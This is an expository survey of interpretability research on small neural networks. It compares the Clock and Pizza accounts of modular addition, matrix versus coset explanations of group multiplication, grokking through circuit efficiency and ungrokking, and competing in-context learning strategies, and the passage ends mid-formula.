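These circles contributed little to the finished network's accuracy. On their own they gave 16.7% accuracy, and removing them from Model A lowered accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. Zhong and colleagues suspect they are left over from earlier in training. In another network without trainable attention, removing such a circle after 600 passes through the data lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%.

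### From Pizza to Clock

Zhong and colleagues varied the attention continuously to find out when networks learn each algorithm. An attention rate of 0 gives Model A's fixed attention, a rate of 1 gives ordinary attention, and values in between blend the two. In one-layer networks, the metrics changed from Pizza-like to Clock-like values as the rate rose, and wider networks needed a higher rate to switch. They attribute the effect of width to the linear layers, which widening strengthens more than attention, because attention still supplies only one number per pair of positions.

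Architecture alone doesn't determine which algorithm a network learns, however. After several tries with a much wider network and full attention, Zhong and colleagues got one that counted as Pizza on both metrics, with a symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. One Clock network had a Pizza-like pattern early in training that later disappeared. Neither algorithm accounts for most of the networks they trained. Only 34% of the successful one-layer networks had circular embeddings, and the share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. Other networks placed the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left the algorithms those networks use for later study.

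Because the change was gradual, they suggested that some networks might be hybrids, with Clock on some circles and Pizza on others. McCracken and colleagues later credited them with showing that the two can coexist in one network, but the earlier work had demonstrated only several copies of Pizza at different frequencies.

### One disc in both networks

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argued in December 2025 that the two kinds of transformer run the same algorithm. They studied groups of neurons that share a frequency, and relied on the simple neuron model of the previous section. With φ and ψ for a neuron's two phases, its input is

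cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ).

Their theorem describes the manifold that the inputs to such a group form, and the result depends on how the two phases are related.

If φ equals ψ in every neuron, the formula becomes

(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ.

The two brackets are the same for every neuron, so two numbers determine the input to the whole group. These numbers are twice the coordinates of Pizza's midpoint, and over all pairs they fill a disc. If the phases aren't tied together, the group's input depends on four numbers: cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. They give one point on a circle for a and another for b, and all such pairs of points form a torus, the surface of a ring. Adding the cosines together and the sines together flattens the torus into the disc, because the two sums are twice the midpoint's coordinates.

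Neither shape contains cos(w(a + b)), which a Clock should already have before the MLP. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally. The theorem assumes that both numbers share one embedding table, that φ and ψ have the same distribution and vary continuously, and that the simple neuron model holds. This last assumption excludes any wave in a + b, and therefore Clock, so the evidence against Clock has to come from trained networks.

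Part of that evidence comes from networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both the supposed Pizza and the supposed Clock, the inputs to a group of neurons with a shared frequency formed the same disc, and two principal components explained more than 99% of their variance. The neurons in the Clock network were also most active when a and b were close together, which was supposed to be a sign of Pizza. For comparison, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained two networks without attention. MLP-Add, which adds the embeddings, also produced a disc, while MLP-Concat, which places them side by side, produced a torus, with about 25% of the variance in each of four components.

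This is strong evidence that the two networks have much more in common than Zhong and colleagues believed, but it is weakest for pairs of nearly opposite numbers, where Clock and Pizza differ most. On a disc, these pairs lie near the centre, where both main components are close to zero. They contribute little to the total variance, so the unexplained 1% could matter for them. The disc also does not explain the earlier finding that Model B, reduced to a single circle, was equally accurate at every difference.

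### The phases between the two formulas

The phases may explain how similar neurons could produce either kind of logit. The previous section gave the algebra for a neuron that squares its input and has equal phases. With unequal phases, the output phase is φ + ψ, and the total over many neurons is proportional to

½ cos(w(a + b − c)) × (1 + the average of cos(w(a − b) + φ − ψ)),

provided the sums φ + ψ cover the circle evenly, whatever the difference φ − ψ. If φ equals ψ everywhere, this comes to cos²(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b − c)), which is Pizza's formula with the factor squared. The false peaks at 2a and 2b in the earlier account of this neuron are the same effect in another form. A ReLU responds in proportion to its input, so there the factor appears without the square. If the differences φ − ψ also cover the circle evenly, the average is zero and Clock's formula remains.

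Simple neurons can thus produce logits like Clock's without any multiplication in the attention heads. Networks with partly matching phases would fall between Clock and Pizza, which fits the gradual transition that Zhong and colleagues observed. They had already noticed that a network with concatenated embeddings usually had very high distance irrelevance, even though it had no attention.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured how closely the phases match by recording which pair (a, b) activates each neuron most. If the phases are equal, this pair lies on the diagonal a = b. The neurons in MLP-Add lay on the diagonal, while those in MLP-Concat were spread widely. Both transformers stayed near the diagonal, with somewhat more spread under ordinary attention. The researchers then compared whole distributions using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is zero when two distributions are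 identical. The distance between the two transformers was 0.024 in the main text and 0.034 in an appendix, while the distance from either transformer to MLP-Concat was between 0.17 and 0.20. The small difference between the transformers was still statistically significant.

The size of this experiment is unclear. In the main text, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe 703 networks drawn from the four architectures, but in the appendices they describe 703 of each architecture, which would make 2,812 in total.

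For deeper networks, the researchers used Betti numbers, which count the separate pieces, loops and enclosed hollows of a shape. A disc is (1, 0, 0), a circle (1, 1, 0) and a torus (1, 2, 1). In 100 networks of each type and depth, the first layer of both transformers and of MLP-Add mostly formed a disc, while MLP-Concat formed a torus. In later layers, all of them moved towards a circle, whose points correspond to the possible answers. The method sometimes classified the logits as a disc, but in every such case that they checked by hand, it had missed a small hole.

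Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also recalculated the two older metrics, gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance. For gradient symmetricity, they used all possible combinations of a, b and c, where Zhong and colleagues had sampled 100. MLP-Add and MLP-Concat were near opposite extremes on both metrics. The two transformers overlapped, and neither metric always distinguished them. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues interpret the metrics as detecting whether φ and ψ differ, and conclude that the two transformers are very close under every measure. Their table doesn't support this for gradient symmetricity, where the discrepancy between the transformers was 0.775, which they label a very strong difference. For distance irrelevance it was 0.208. Fixed and trainable attention lead to measurably different networks, even if the difference is smaller than the names Clock and Pizza suggest.

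The attention heads may also do some real multiplication. In transformers with ordinary attention, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a few neurons whose input combined the simple form with a wave in a + b. They describe the attention as a weak nonlinearity, too weak to supply this wave to all the neurons. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, the heads multiplied waves at only two of the five frequencies, so it could be a hybrid of the kind Zhong and colleagues had in mind. This could be tested by isolating each frequency and checking whether the logits shrink for opposite numbers only at the three frequencies where the heads did not multiply waves.

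### When two procedures count as the same

The parallel copies at different frequencies aren't in dispute. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues accept separate circuits for each frequency, and the experiments with isolated circles show that Model A needs more than one circle. The claim that one network contains two algorithms has much weaker support. It rested on a conjecture about intermediate networks, but intermediate phases could explain those networks without a second algorithm.

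Whether Clock and Pizza are distinct depends partly on how much detail counts as part of an algorithm. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two versions of breadth-first search, a method that explores a network of points by visiting all neighbours of a point before moving further out. One programmer may store the points in a linked list and another in a queue, and the compiled code may look very different, but both have written breadth-first search. At this level, Clock and Pizza are one algorithm, because both combine several wave-shaped filters that agree only on the right answer. They are two algorithms if the individual steps count, because Clock computes the summed angle by multiplication, while Pizza averages two points and fails when they are opposite.

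Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a formal criterion by which two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They add that equivalence depends on the chosen level of abstraction, and that attempts to define it without one lead to pathological results. By this criterion, the two formulas in this section aren't equivalent, because a network with Pizza's factor in its logits doesn't implement Clock's formula. The broader description in terms of filters covers both.

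Sun and Toneva also tested a way to estimate equivalence from networks' internal vectors. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 transformers for each program. Four of the programs sort the list and two count duplicates. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The sorting programs were thus distinct but much closer to each other than to the counting programs, and the phases suggest that Clock and Pizza are related in a similar way.

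No direct reply to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues seems to have appeared in 2026. Sager and colleagues still treat Pizza as a separate algorithm and report that none of their networks learned it. Adding Pizza's formula to Clock's improved the fit to their networks' logits by at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 for artificial Pizza logits. Distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990 in their main comparison. But their networks received the two numbers side by side, as MLP-Concat does, so a torus would explain these results equally well.

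Sager and colleagues count two networks as running the same algorithm if they share the Fourier computation, however many neurons carry it out. They trained pairs of networks from the same starting weights and changed only how strongly training adjusted each neuron. The standard method concentrated the computation in the equivalent of about 154 of 256 neurons, and the modified method spread it over 254. The spread-out networks were more robust to random deletion of neurons. The concentrated ones later learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by recruiting neurons they had barely used for addition.

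## Group multiplication: matrices or cosets?

Clock and Pizza both use waves, but two research teams that studied networks trained to combine permutations reached conclusions that seem to have nothing in common. One team concluded that the network multiplies matrices, which is a continuous calculation. The other, using the same architecture and task, concluded that the network sorts permutations into sets and works out which sets can't contain the answer.

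### Six permutations of three objects

A permutation rearranges objects. The six permutations of three objects form the group S3. The permutation written 231 moves the object in place 1 to place 2, the object in place 2 to place 3, and the object in place 3 to place 1. The product ab means doing b first, then a. Unlike in addition, the order matters. If a is 213, which swaps the first two objects, and b is 132, which swaps the last two, then ab is 231 but ba is 312.

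S3 is a group because combining any two of its elements gives an element of S3, (ab)c equals a(bc), one element (123) changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The numbers on a clock face also form a group under addition modulo 12.

A subgroup is a smaller group inside a larger one. The permutations 123 and 213 form a subgroup, because both leave the third object where it is and so does any combination of them. Combining every member of a subgroup with the same element of the larger group gives a coset. Applying 132 after each of these two permutations gives 132 and 312, which both move the third object to place 2. Applying it before each of them gives 132 and 231, which both move the second object to place 3. For this subgroup, a permutation's coset therefore identifies either where the third object goes or which object goes to place 3, depending on the order of combination.

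A matrix representation assigns a matrix to each group element, so that multiplying the matrices for two elements gives the matrix for their product. The elements of S3 can be treated as permutations of the numbered corners of an equilateral triangle centred on the origin. Each permutation is a rotation or reflection of the plane, so a 2 × 2 matrix can carry it out. The matrix for 231 turns the triangle by 120 degrees, and the matrix for 213 reflects it. This representation is irreducible, meaning it doesn't split into smaller ones. Another irreducible representation, the sign, assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others.

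### Matrices and a trace

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed an algorithm that works for any finite group. It has three steps, where ρ(a) is the matrix that represents the group element a.

1. The embeddings turn the inputs a and b into ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The neurons compute the product ρ(a)ρ(b), which is ρ(ab).
3. The output weights give each candidate c the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹) as its logit, where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c.

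The trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, is largest for the identity matrix, which appears when c is the right answer. In the triangle representation, the trace is 2 for the identity, 0 for a reflection and −1 for a 120-degree rotation. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the trace is twice the cosine from the Fourier algorithm.

They tested this in detail on S5, the 120 permutations of five objects. The network had separate embeddings for the two inputs, one layer of 128 ReLU neurons and an output layer. It used two of the group's irreducible representations: the sign, and the "standard" representation, which consists of 4 × 4 matrices that permute the five corners of a four-dimensional counterpart of the triangle. Together they accounted for 99.9% of the variance in each embedding. Seven neurons handled the sign, 119 handled the standard representation, and two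 never fired.

The traces of the two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and using only this part lowered the loss by 70%. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the standard representation of ab from the neurons' activity, the loss rose from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, above the 4.79 from uniform guessing. Removing the sign of ab raised it only to 0.0009. The two representations form parallel circuits on the same input, but the sign circuit adds little because it only separates one half of the group from the other.

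The weak point is the multiplication in step 2. Terms in ρ(ab) accounted for only 11.3% of the variance of the standard neurons, and separate terms in ρ(a) and ρ(b) accounted for most of the rest. Removing those separate terms didn't hurt performance, so the network does rely on ρ(ab). But the researchers didn't explain how ReLU neurons produce a matrix product.

### Neurons that rule out cosets

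In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained 128 networks of the same design on S5 and 100 larger ones on S6. They noticed that the input to a neuron took only a few distinct values, and that permutations that gave the same value formed a coset.

A neuron of this kind for S3 could test whether ab moves object 3 to place 1. Places 1, 2 and 3 have the values 1, 0 and −1. First b moves object 3 to some place, and then a moves the object in some place to place 1. The neuron receives the value of the place a takes from, minus the value of the place b moves object 3 to. If the two places are the same, the difference is zero and ab moves object 3 to place 1. If the difference is positive, the neuron fires, and its output weights lower the score of every candidate that moves object 3 to place 1. The ReLU sets negative differences to zero, so other neurons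 have to cover those cases.

Nine such neurons, one for each object and place, are enough for S3. For a = 213 and b = 132, three of them fire. They rule out permutations that send object 2 to place 1 (with strength 1), object 2 to place 2 (strength 2) or object 3 to place 2 (strength 1). This leaves only 231, the right answer. S5 has 25 pairs of object and place, and knowing which pairs a permutation matches is enough to identify it. The networks also used cosets of other subgroups.

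To measure this, Stander and colleagues added up a neuron's variance within each coset of a subgroup and divided the total by the neuron's overall variance. They searched all 156 subgroups of S5 and all 1,455 of S6 for the lowest ratio. This ratio was below 1 for over 99.2% of neurons and below 10⁻⁶ for the vast majority. Removing the neurons with a ratio of 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks, and the other two still reached 98% and 99%.

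They concluded that the networks do not multiply matrices, except for the 1 × 1 matrices of the sign representation. They found no table of larger matrices in the weights. The output weights of neurons concentrated on the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4%. The correlation was about zero between neurons that used different subgroups of the same type, even though such neurons often share a representation. They also argued that the logits resemble traces only because the network in effect counts the cosets that ab and c share.

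Their interventions on the S5 networks worked as predicted, which supported the coset account. But in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the interventions on networks that add mod 53. Because 53 is prime, the only subgroups are 0 by itself and the whole group, so a network can't solve this task with cosets.

| Change | Accuracy on S5 | Accuracy on addition mod 53 |
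|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace the ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every change had the same kind of effect in both tasks, so these results can't count as evidence for cosets in particular.

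### The corners of the triangle

Wu and colleagues found a structure in the weights that both earlier teams had missed. They call it a ρ-set, a small set of vectors that the matrices of a representation only rearrange. For S3, these vectors are the corners of the triangle. In trained networks, the researchers found the corners of a tetrahedron for S4 and of an icosahedron for A5, the group of even permutations of five objects.

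The values 1, 0 and −1 in the S3 neuron are, up to scale, the positions of the three corners along a line 30 degrees from corner 1. A matrix moves the corners, so the neuron's input is a combination of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues found. Because there are only three corners, the input takes three values on each side, one per coset, as Stander and colleagues found.

In general, let u be a fixed direction. For every pair of vectors p and q in the ρ-set, the network has a neuron, or several that add up to one, with the activation

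ReLU(pᵀρ(a)u − uᵀρ(b)q)

and the output weight −pᵀρ(c)q for candidate c. The first term in the activation is the position along u of the vector that a carries to p, and the second is the position of the vector to which b carries q. If they are the same vector, ab carries q to p and the activation is zero. The output weight is lowest for candidates that carry q to p. No step multiplies ρ(a) by ρ(b), but the sum over all pairs depends only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which is the identity when c is the right answer.

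The table compares this sum with the trace for a = 213 and b = 132. It uses corners at distance 1 from the centre and the earlier values 1, 0 and −1.

| Candidate | Trace | Sum over the nine neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 231 | 2 | 2 |
| 213 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 132 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 321 | 0 | −1 |
| 123 | −1 | −1 |
| 312 | −1 | −1 |

Both columns give the same answer, and each explains 80% of the other's variance. So even though traces explain 84.8% of a network's logits, its neurons may never compute a trace. Counting shared cosets doesn't distinguish the two accounts either. In the triangle representation, the trace equals the number of objects that ab and c move to the same place, minus one, so the count and the trace give the same ranking.

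Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's weights on one side come from a ρ-set if and only if they are constant on cosets and built from a single irreducible representation. Neither property is enough alone. A neuron that computed the trace itself would belong to one representation, but for the standard representation of S5 it wouldn't be constant on cosets. A neuron could also be constant on cosets while mixing several representations, and the coset account doesn't explain why the trained neurons don't mix them.

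The test for set membership and the matrix code coexist in the third sense, as two true descriptions of one process. They describe the same weights, so a good fit for one is no evidence against the other. McCracken and colleagues wrote that the coset circuits refuted the claim that networks compose group elements through representations. The circuits did undermine the idea that networks explicitly multiply matrices, but not the finding that the neurons use representations.

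### Proofs as a measure of understanding

Wu and colleagues also proposed a stricter test of an explanation, using it to prove how accurate a network is. Running all 14,400 pairs in S5 through the network proves its accuracy without any understanding of how it works, so a good explanation should allow a shorter proof.

Their program takes a network and a proposed explanation and builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates this network's margin, the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one. For ρ-sets the margin is the same for every pair, so one run is enough to find it. For each pair, the program then computes an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones. If the margin is larger than this limit, the real network must be right on that pair. The share of such pairs is a lower bound on accuracy. The bound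 holds even if the explanation is wrong, though it may then be too low.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to 100 networks trained on S5.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Run every pair | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Coset explanation | 0% | not reported |
| ρ-set explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 s |

The bound averaged 50.4%, but it was at least 95% for 45 of the networks and close to zero for about half. In many of the failures, the researchers found that the direction u varied between neurons or that some pairs of vectors had no neuron, contrary to the explanation. Variation in u was associated with higher loss and larger weights. In the 55 networks with neither problem, the bound averaged 91.7%.

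A bound of zero doesn't refute an explanation. The coset account gives no exact values for the weights, so the bound has to be computed for the worst case, and Wu and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions may have been too pessimistic. The timings also leave out the work of finding the explanation. For each network, Wu and colleagues ran an unreliable clustering step several times and kept the version with the best bound. The method gave no useful bounds on the loss.

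Even so, the proofs revealed a gap that the earlier measurements had not shown. All the networks, including those for which the proof failed, had neurons that were constant on cosets and built from single representations. An explanation can therefore fit nearly every neuron without accounting for how the neurons together produce the answer.

### Dihedral and other groups

Chughtai and colleagues tested their algorithm on seven groups, using four MLPs and four transformers for each. Two were the dihedral groups D59 and D61, which consist of the rotations and reflections of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, just as S3 consists of those of a triangle. The representations used by the D59 MLPs explained 99.7% of the variance in the embeddings and 98.5% in the output weights. The figures for the other groups were similar.

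Networks differed in which representations they learned, even when only the random start changed. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, meaning that all the networks use the same family of circuits but each uses its own selection. They were puzzled that, among 50 networks trained on S5, the standard representation was much more common than another one that also consists of 4 × 4 matrices. Wu and colleagues explain this by the size of the ρ-sets. The standard representation needs five vectors, so a complete circuit takes 5² = 25 neurons, whereas the other needs ten vectors and 100 neurons. The representation with 6 × 6 matrices would need 400 neurons, and none of the 50 networks learned it.

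The ρ-set explanation fits other groups less well. Wu and colleagues found one of the two departures in 48% of their networks for S4 and in 78% for A5. Missing pairs were more common where the ρ-sets are large relative to the group, which should make dihedral groups difficult. The smallest useful ρ-set for D59 has 59 vectors, so a complete circuit would need 3,481 neurons. Wu and colleagues suspect that networks with missing pairs approximate the full sum from a sample, much as neurons with evenly spread phases do in modular addition.

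Theoretical work in 2026 addresses why neurons settle on single representations. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) analyses networks whose neurons apply a polynomial instead of a ReLU. It reports that each neuron specialises in one irreducible representation, and that the network learns the representations one at a time, starting with those that matter most in the input encoding. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) includes experiments on a group of 21 elements that combines a cycle of seven with a cycle of three. The group's 1 × 1 representations carry no information about the cycle of seven, so a network has to learn 3 × 3 matrices to solve the task.

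In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) asked whether networks learn facts about a group that go beyond its multiplication table. They trained MLPs and transformers on cyclic, symmetric and dihedral groups, including D30 and D240. For some subgroups, a linear probe on the activations reliably detected whether both inputs belonged to the subgroup. This is weak evidence for coset circuits, and weaker still for the MLPs, because each element has its own input unit there and a probe could read membership from the raw input.

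The same networks showed no sign of a separate rule for the identity element, which leaves every other element unchanged. Their accuracy on products with the identity rose in step with their overall accuracy. When Kvinge and colleagues left an element g out of training entirely, no network could reliably predict that combining g with the identity gives g, although a person who knows the rule can apply it to any new symbol.

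### Evidence that could favour one account

The logits of wrong answers offer a direct test, because a network that computes traces should give the same logit to all candidates with the same trace. In the S3 example, the three swaps all have trace 0, but the nine neurons score them 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Chughtai and colleagues found that the 15% of logit variance that traces don't explain had no effect on the loss, so they treated it as noise. But if that variance follows the pattern expected from a ρ-set, the algorithm produces it.

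Individual neurons could also distinguish the two accounts. A neuron that belongs to one representation but varies within cosets would be evidence for the matrix account, and one that is constant on cosets but mixes representations would be evidence for the coset account. Neither kind seems common in the networks for S5.

Which description fits better also depends on the group. When n is prime, the group of integers mod n has no useful subgroups, but the weights of a network that adds mod n still fit representations closely. Matrices are therefore the more general description, unless one accepts McCracken and colleagues' looser "approximate cosets". In S5, however, the number of vectors in a ρ-set is a better predictor than matrix size of which representations networks tend to learn, and that number depends on the subgroups.

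## Memorised answers and a general rule in one network

A network that memorises its training examples and later learns a general rule has two physically separate circuits, whereas the matrix and coset accounts describe the same weights. For part of training, both circuits contribute to the network's answers. The best-studied case is the modular addition network of Nanda and colleagues, which generalised to unseen pairs long after memorising its training pairs. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

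### Two circuits at once

Training and test loss both stay nearly flat during most of the delay, so Nanda and colleagues looked for measures that do change. They already knew the finished network adds using waves at five frequencies. Memorised answers don't follow this pattern and should be spread over all frequencies, so the researchers could measure the contributions of memorisation and the general rule separately.

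- Restricted loss is the loss when only the waves in a + b at the five frequencies remain in the logits. It is low if the general rule works by itself.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the five frequencies are missing from the logits. It is low if the network can answer these pairs from memory.

The two measures divide training into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs (passes through the training pairs) | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
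|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | low | high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During circuit formation, the training loss stays low even though the excluded loss rises. The network therefore gradually shifts from memory to the rule for its training answers. Both circuits are present, but the memorised part still interferes with the answers to unseen pairs. Test loss drops only once training has removed most of the memorised part.

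*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) uses a simple model in which this happens. The rule raises the logit of the right answer on every pair. The memorising circuit does the same on training pairs, but on unseen pairs it raises the logit of a wrong answer. Suppose there are 113 possible answers and the strengths of the two circuits always add up to 20.

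| Strength of the rule | Strength of memorisation | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 16 |
| 8 | 12 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.0 |
| 12 | 8 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| 18 | 2 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ |

The right answer to a training pair has a logit of 20 no matter how the strength is divided between the memorising circuit and the rule circuit. On unseen pairs, the network switches from wrong to right when the rule circuit becomes the stronger one. A gradual shift between the two circuits can therefore produce a sudden jump in test accuracy.

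Researchers can't use restricted or excluded loss to forecast when a new network will generalise, because they must know which frequencies the finished network uses before they can calculate either measure.

### Why the rule takes over

Perfect training accuracy doesn't end training, because larger logits still reduce the loss. Weight decay pushes the other way. With P for the parameter norm (the square root of the sum of all squared weights), the network minimises

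prediction loss + α × ½P².

Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with a small parameter norm. If the rule is more efficient than memorisation, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the rule and weakening the memorising circuit. For test loss to fall late, the rule must also take longer to learn than memorisation. In a simulation with two adjustable circuits, test loss fell late when both conditions held. It never fell when the rule was the less efficient circuit, and it fell without delay when both circuits were equally quick to learn.

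The less efficient circuit may disappear or only become weaker. In the model, multiplying all of a circuit's parameters by c multiplies its logits by c^κ, so a circuit of strength w has a squared norm proportional to w^(2/κ). When κ is below 2, doubling a circuit's strength more than doubles its squared norm, so using both circuits gives the smallest total squared norm for a given total strength. In the simulation, κ was 1.2 and memorisation needed twice the norm of the rule. If the squared norms of the two circuits add, the mixture with the smallest total makes the rule eight times as strong as memorisation. When κ is above 2, using the more efficient circuit alone gives the smallest squared norm.

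The amount of data determines which circuit is more efficient. A rule that already answers a new training pair doesn't have to change when that pair is added. A memorising circuit must store almost every new pair, so it needs a larger norm to produce the same logits. Varma and colleagues concluded that the two circuits should be equally efficient at some critical dataset size, and that memorisation should be more efficient below it. Stronger weight decay penalises both circuits alike, so it shouldn't change the critical size.

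### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

To test the account, Varma and colleagues first measured the efficiency of each circuit separately. They trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorised, and others on large datasets, so that the rule dominated. For logits of a given size, the norm of the memorising networks grew with the dataset, while the norm of the rule-dominated networks stayed the same. Both norms varied considerably with the random starting weights.

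The theory also predicts that a network can lose a rule it has already learned. The researchers trained networks on all 12,769 pairs for addition mod 113, then continued training on small subsets of those pairs. They used seven subset sizes between 390 and 1,494, with ten random seeds each. On the smaller of these subsets, test accuracy fell to almost zero while training accuracy stayed perfect, an effect they named ungrokking. The transition was sharp and occurred at the same subset size for different strengths of weight decay. They also found ungrokking in other modular arithmetic and permutation tasks, and in most of these the transition didn't depend on weight decay either.

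Near the critical size, the two circuits might balance and produce middling test accuracy, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, and at least six clearly ended in this state. One of their examples reached 83% test accuracy. Semi-grokking supports the theory less strongly than ungrokking does, because the theory allows semi-grokking but doesn't require it. The balance may also be temporary. One network stayed at about 55% for ten million epochs before it reached 100%, and the researchers suspect many of the others would have generalised fully with more training.

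The critical size depends on a network's training history as well as on the task. Networks trained from scratch needed about 2,000 pairs to reach about 70% test accuracy, whereas networks that had already learned the rule kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues therefore call it an oversimplified concept. They consider their account's dependence on weight decay its biggest limitation, since other researchers have observed grokking without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent may favour efficient circuits even without it, but they didn't test this.

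Later experiments by Muşat support the account's claim that weight decay favours structures that generalise. In his small networks with two-dimensional embeddings, stronger weight decay reduced the average number of defects in the grids from 102 to 32, and accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 18% to around 50%. However, the defects complicate Varma and colleagues' explanation of the sharp transition, which assumes that no circuits lie between memorisation and the full rule. A grid with a few defects seems to be such an intermediate circuit. These intermediate solutions may be less common in wider networks, which can form several complete circles.

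### Retrieval and inference from a prompt

Memory and general procedures also compete in in-context learning, where a network learns from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, studied this in two-layer transformers trained on random sequences from Markov chains, where each symbol's probability depends only on the symbol before it. Each training sequence came from one of N fixed chains, with N between 4 and 2,048.

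The network can predict the next symbol by retrieval or by inference. Retrieval estimates how likely each training chain is to have produced the prompt and averages the chains' predictions, weighted by those probabilities. Inference counts what followed each symbol in the prompt, without using the training chains. Suppose the network has seen two chains equally often, and B follows A with probability 0.9 in one and 0.2 in the other. In a prompt from a new chain, A occurs ten times and B follows it five times. Inference gives B a probability of 0.5 after the next A. Retrieval gives it 0.24, because the second chain is about 18 times as likely as the first to have produced these counts.

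Both approaches can use pairs of successive symbols, as here, or only the overall frequency of each symbol, which makes four algorithms. At each stage of training, Park and colleagues fitted a weighted average of the four algorithms' predictions to the network's own predictions, and the fit was almost perfect. Networks trained on few chains relied on retrieval, and those trained on many relied on inference. With 64 chains, the network came to rely mainly on inference from pairs early in training, but after about 1,000 steps it slowly shifted to retrieval, which predicts familiar chains better. Park and colleagues fitted the weights using only familiar chains, yet the weights also predicted how performance on new chains would improve and then decline.

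This success makes the mixture more than a flexible curve fit, but the mixture still describes only the network's outputs. A network could produce the same outputs without computing four predictions and averaging them. The evidence from inside the network is preliminary. Park and colleagues could reconstruct the training chains from MLP neurons when retrieval dominated, but not when inference dominated.

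Making the network larger can make it more likely to memorise answers than to learn the general rule. With embeddings four times as wide, the network needed 16 times as many chains before inference from pairs appeared.

### Strategies that share a layer

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied a similar change of strategy inside the network. They trained two-layer transformers without MLP layers to label handwritten characters. Each prompt showed two characters with their labels, then a third character from the same class as one of the first two. The 12,800 classes kept the same labels throughout training, so the network could either copy the label from the prompt or remember it.

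Swapping the two labels in the prompt shows whether a network learns from the prompt or relies on memory. Suppose character X had label 24 in training and Y had 25, but the prompt now pairs X with 25 and Y with 24. Asked about X, a network that learns from the prompt will answer 25, and one that relies on memory will answer 24. The networks first followed the prompt and later memory. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences.

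In the later strategy, the networks used memory to choose between the labels in the prompt. They weren't relying on recall alone, because they did little better than chance when the right label was missing. Singh and colleagues call this strategy context-constrained in-weights learning.

Both strategies use second-layer attention heads that find a label in the prompt and copy it to the output, but they differ in the first layer. Early in training, first-layer heads copy information about each character to the position of its label, so the second layer can find the label whose character matches the new character. Later, the first-layer heads attend to the label itself. The researchers believe these heads then convert the label into something like a typical character of its class, which the second layer can match in the same way, but they couldn't verify this directly.

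The researchers verified the division between the layers by combining weights from different stages of training. When they replaced the second layer of earlier networks with the one from the end of training, the behaviour hardly changed, except at the very start of training. When they froze the first layer partway through training, the shift between strategies stopped at that point.

The shared layer also helps in-context learning to develop. Singh and colleagues trained a network on data with new labels in every prompt, so that memory was useless, and it learned very slowly. It learned quickly when they gave it the second layer from a fully trained network that relied on memory. That layer might have kept traces of earlier in-context learning, so they repeated the experiment with a second layer from a network trained only on data that in-context learning can't solve. This layer still helped,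 but only if they took it after the network had seen between about 10 million and 32 million training sequences. Later versions were apparently too specialised.

A small mathematical model reproduces this mixture of competition and cooperation. The in-context strategy needs three components a, b and c, and the memory strategy needs d, b and c, where each letter is a vector that training must adjust to a target value. For the in-context strategy, the error is

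L₁ = ‖a* ⊗ b* ⊗ c* − a ⊗ b ⊗ c‖²,

where the stars mark the target values and ⊗ forms all products of the vectors' entries. L₂ is the same expression with d in place of a. The total loss is

(L₁ + μ) × L₂ + α‖a ⊗ d‖².

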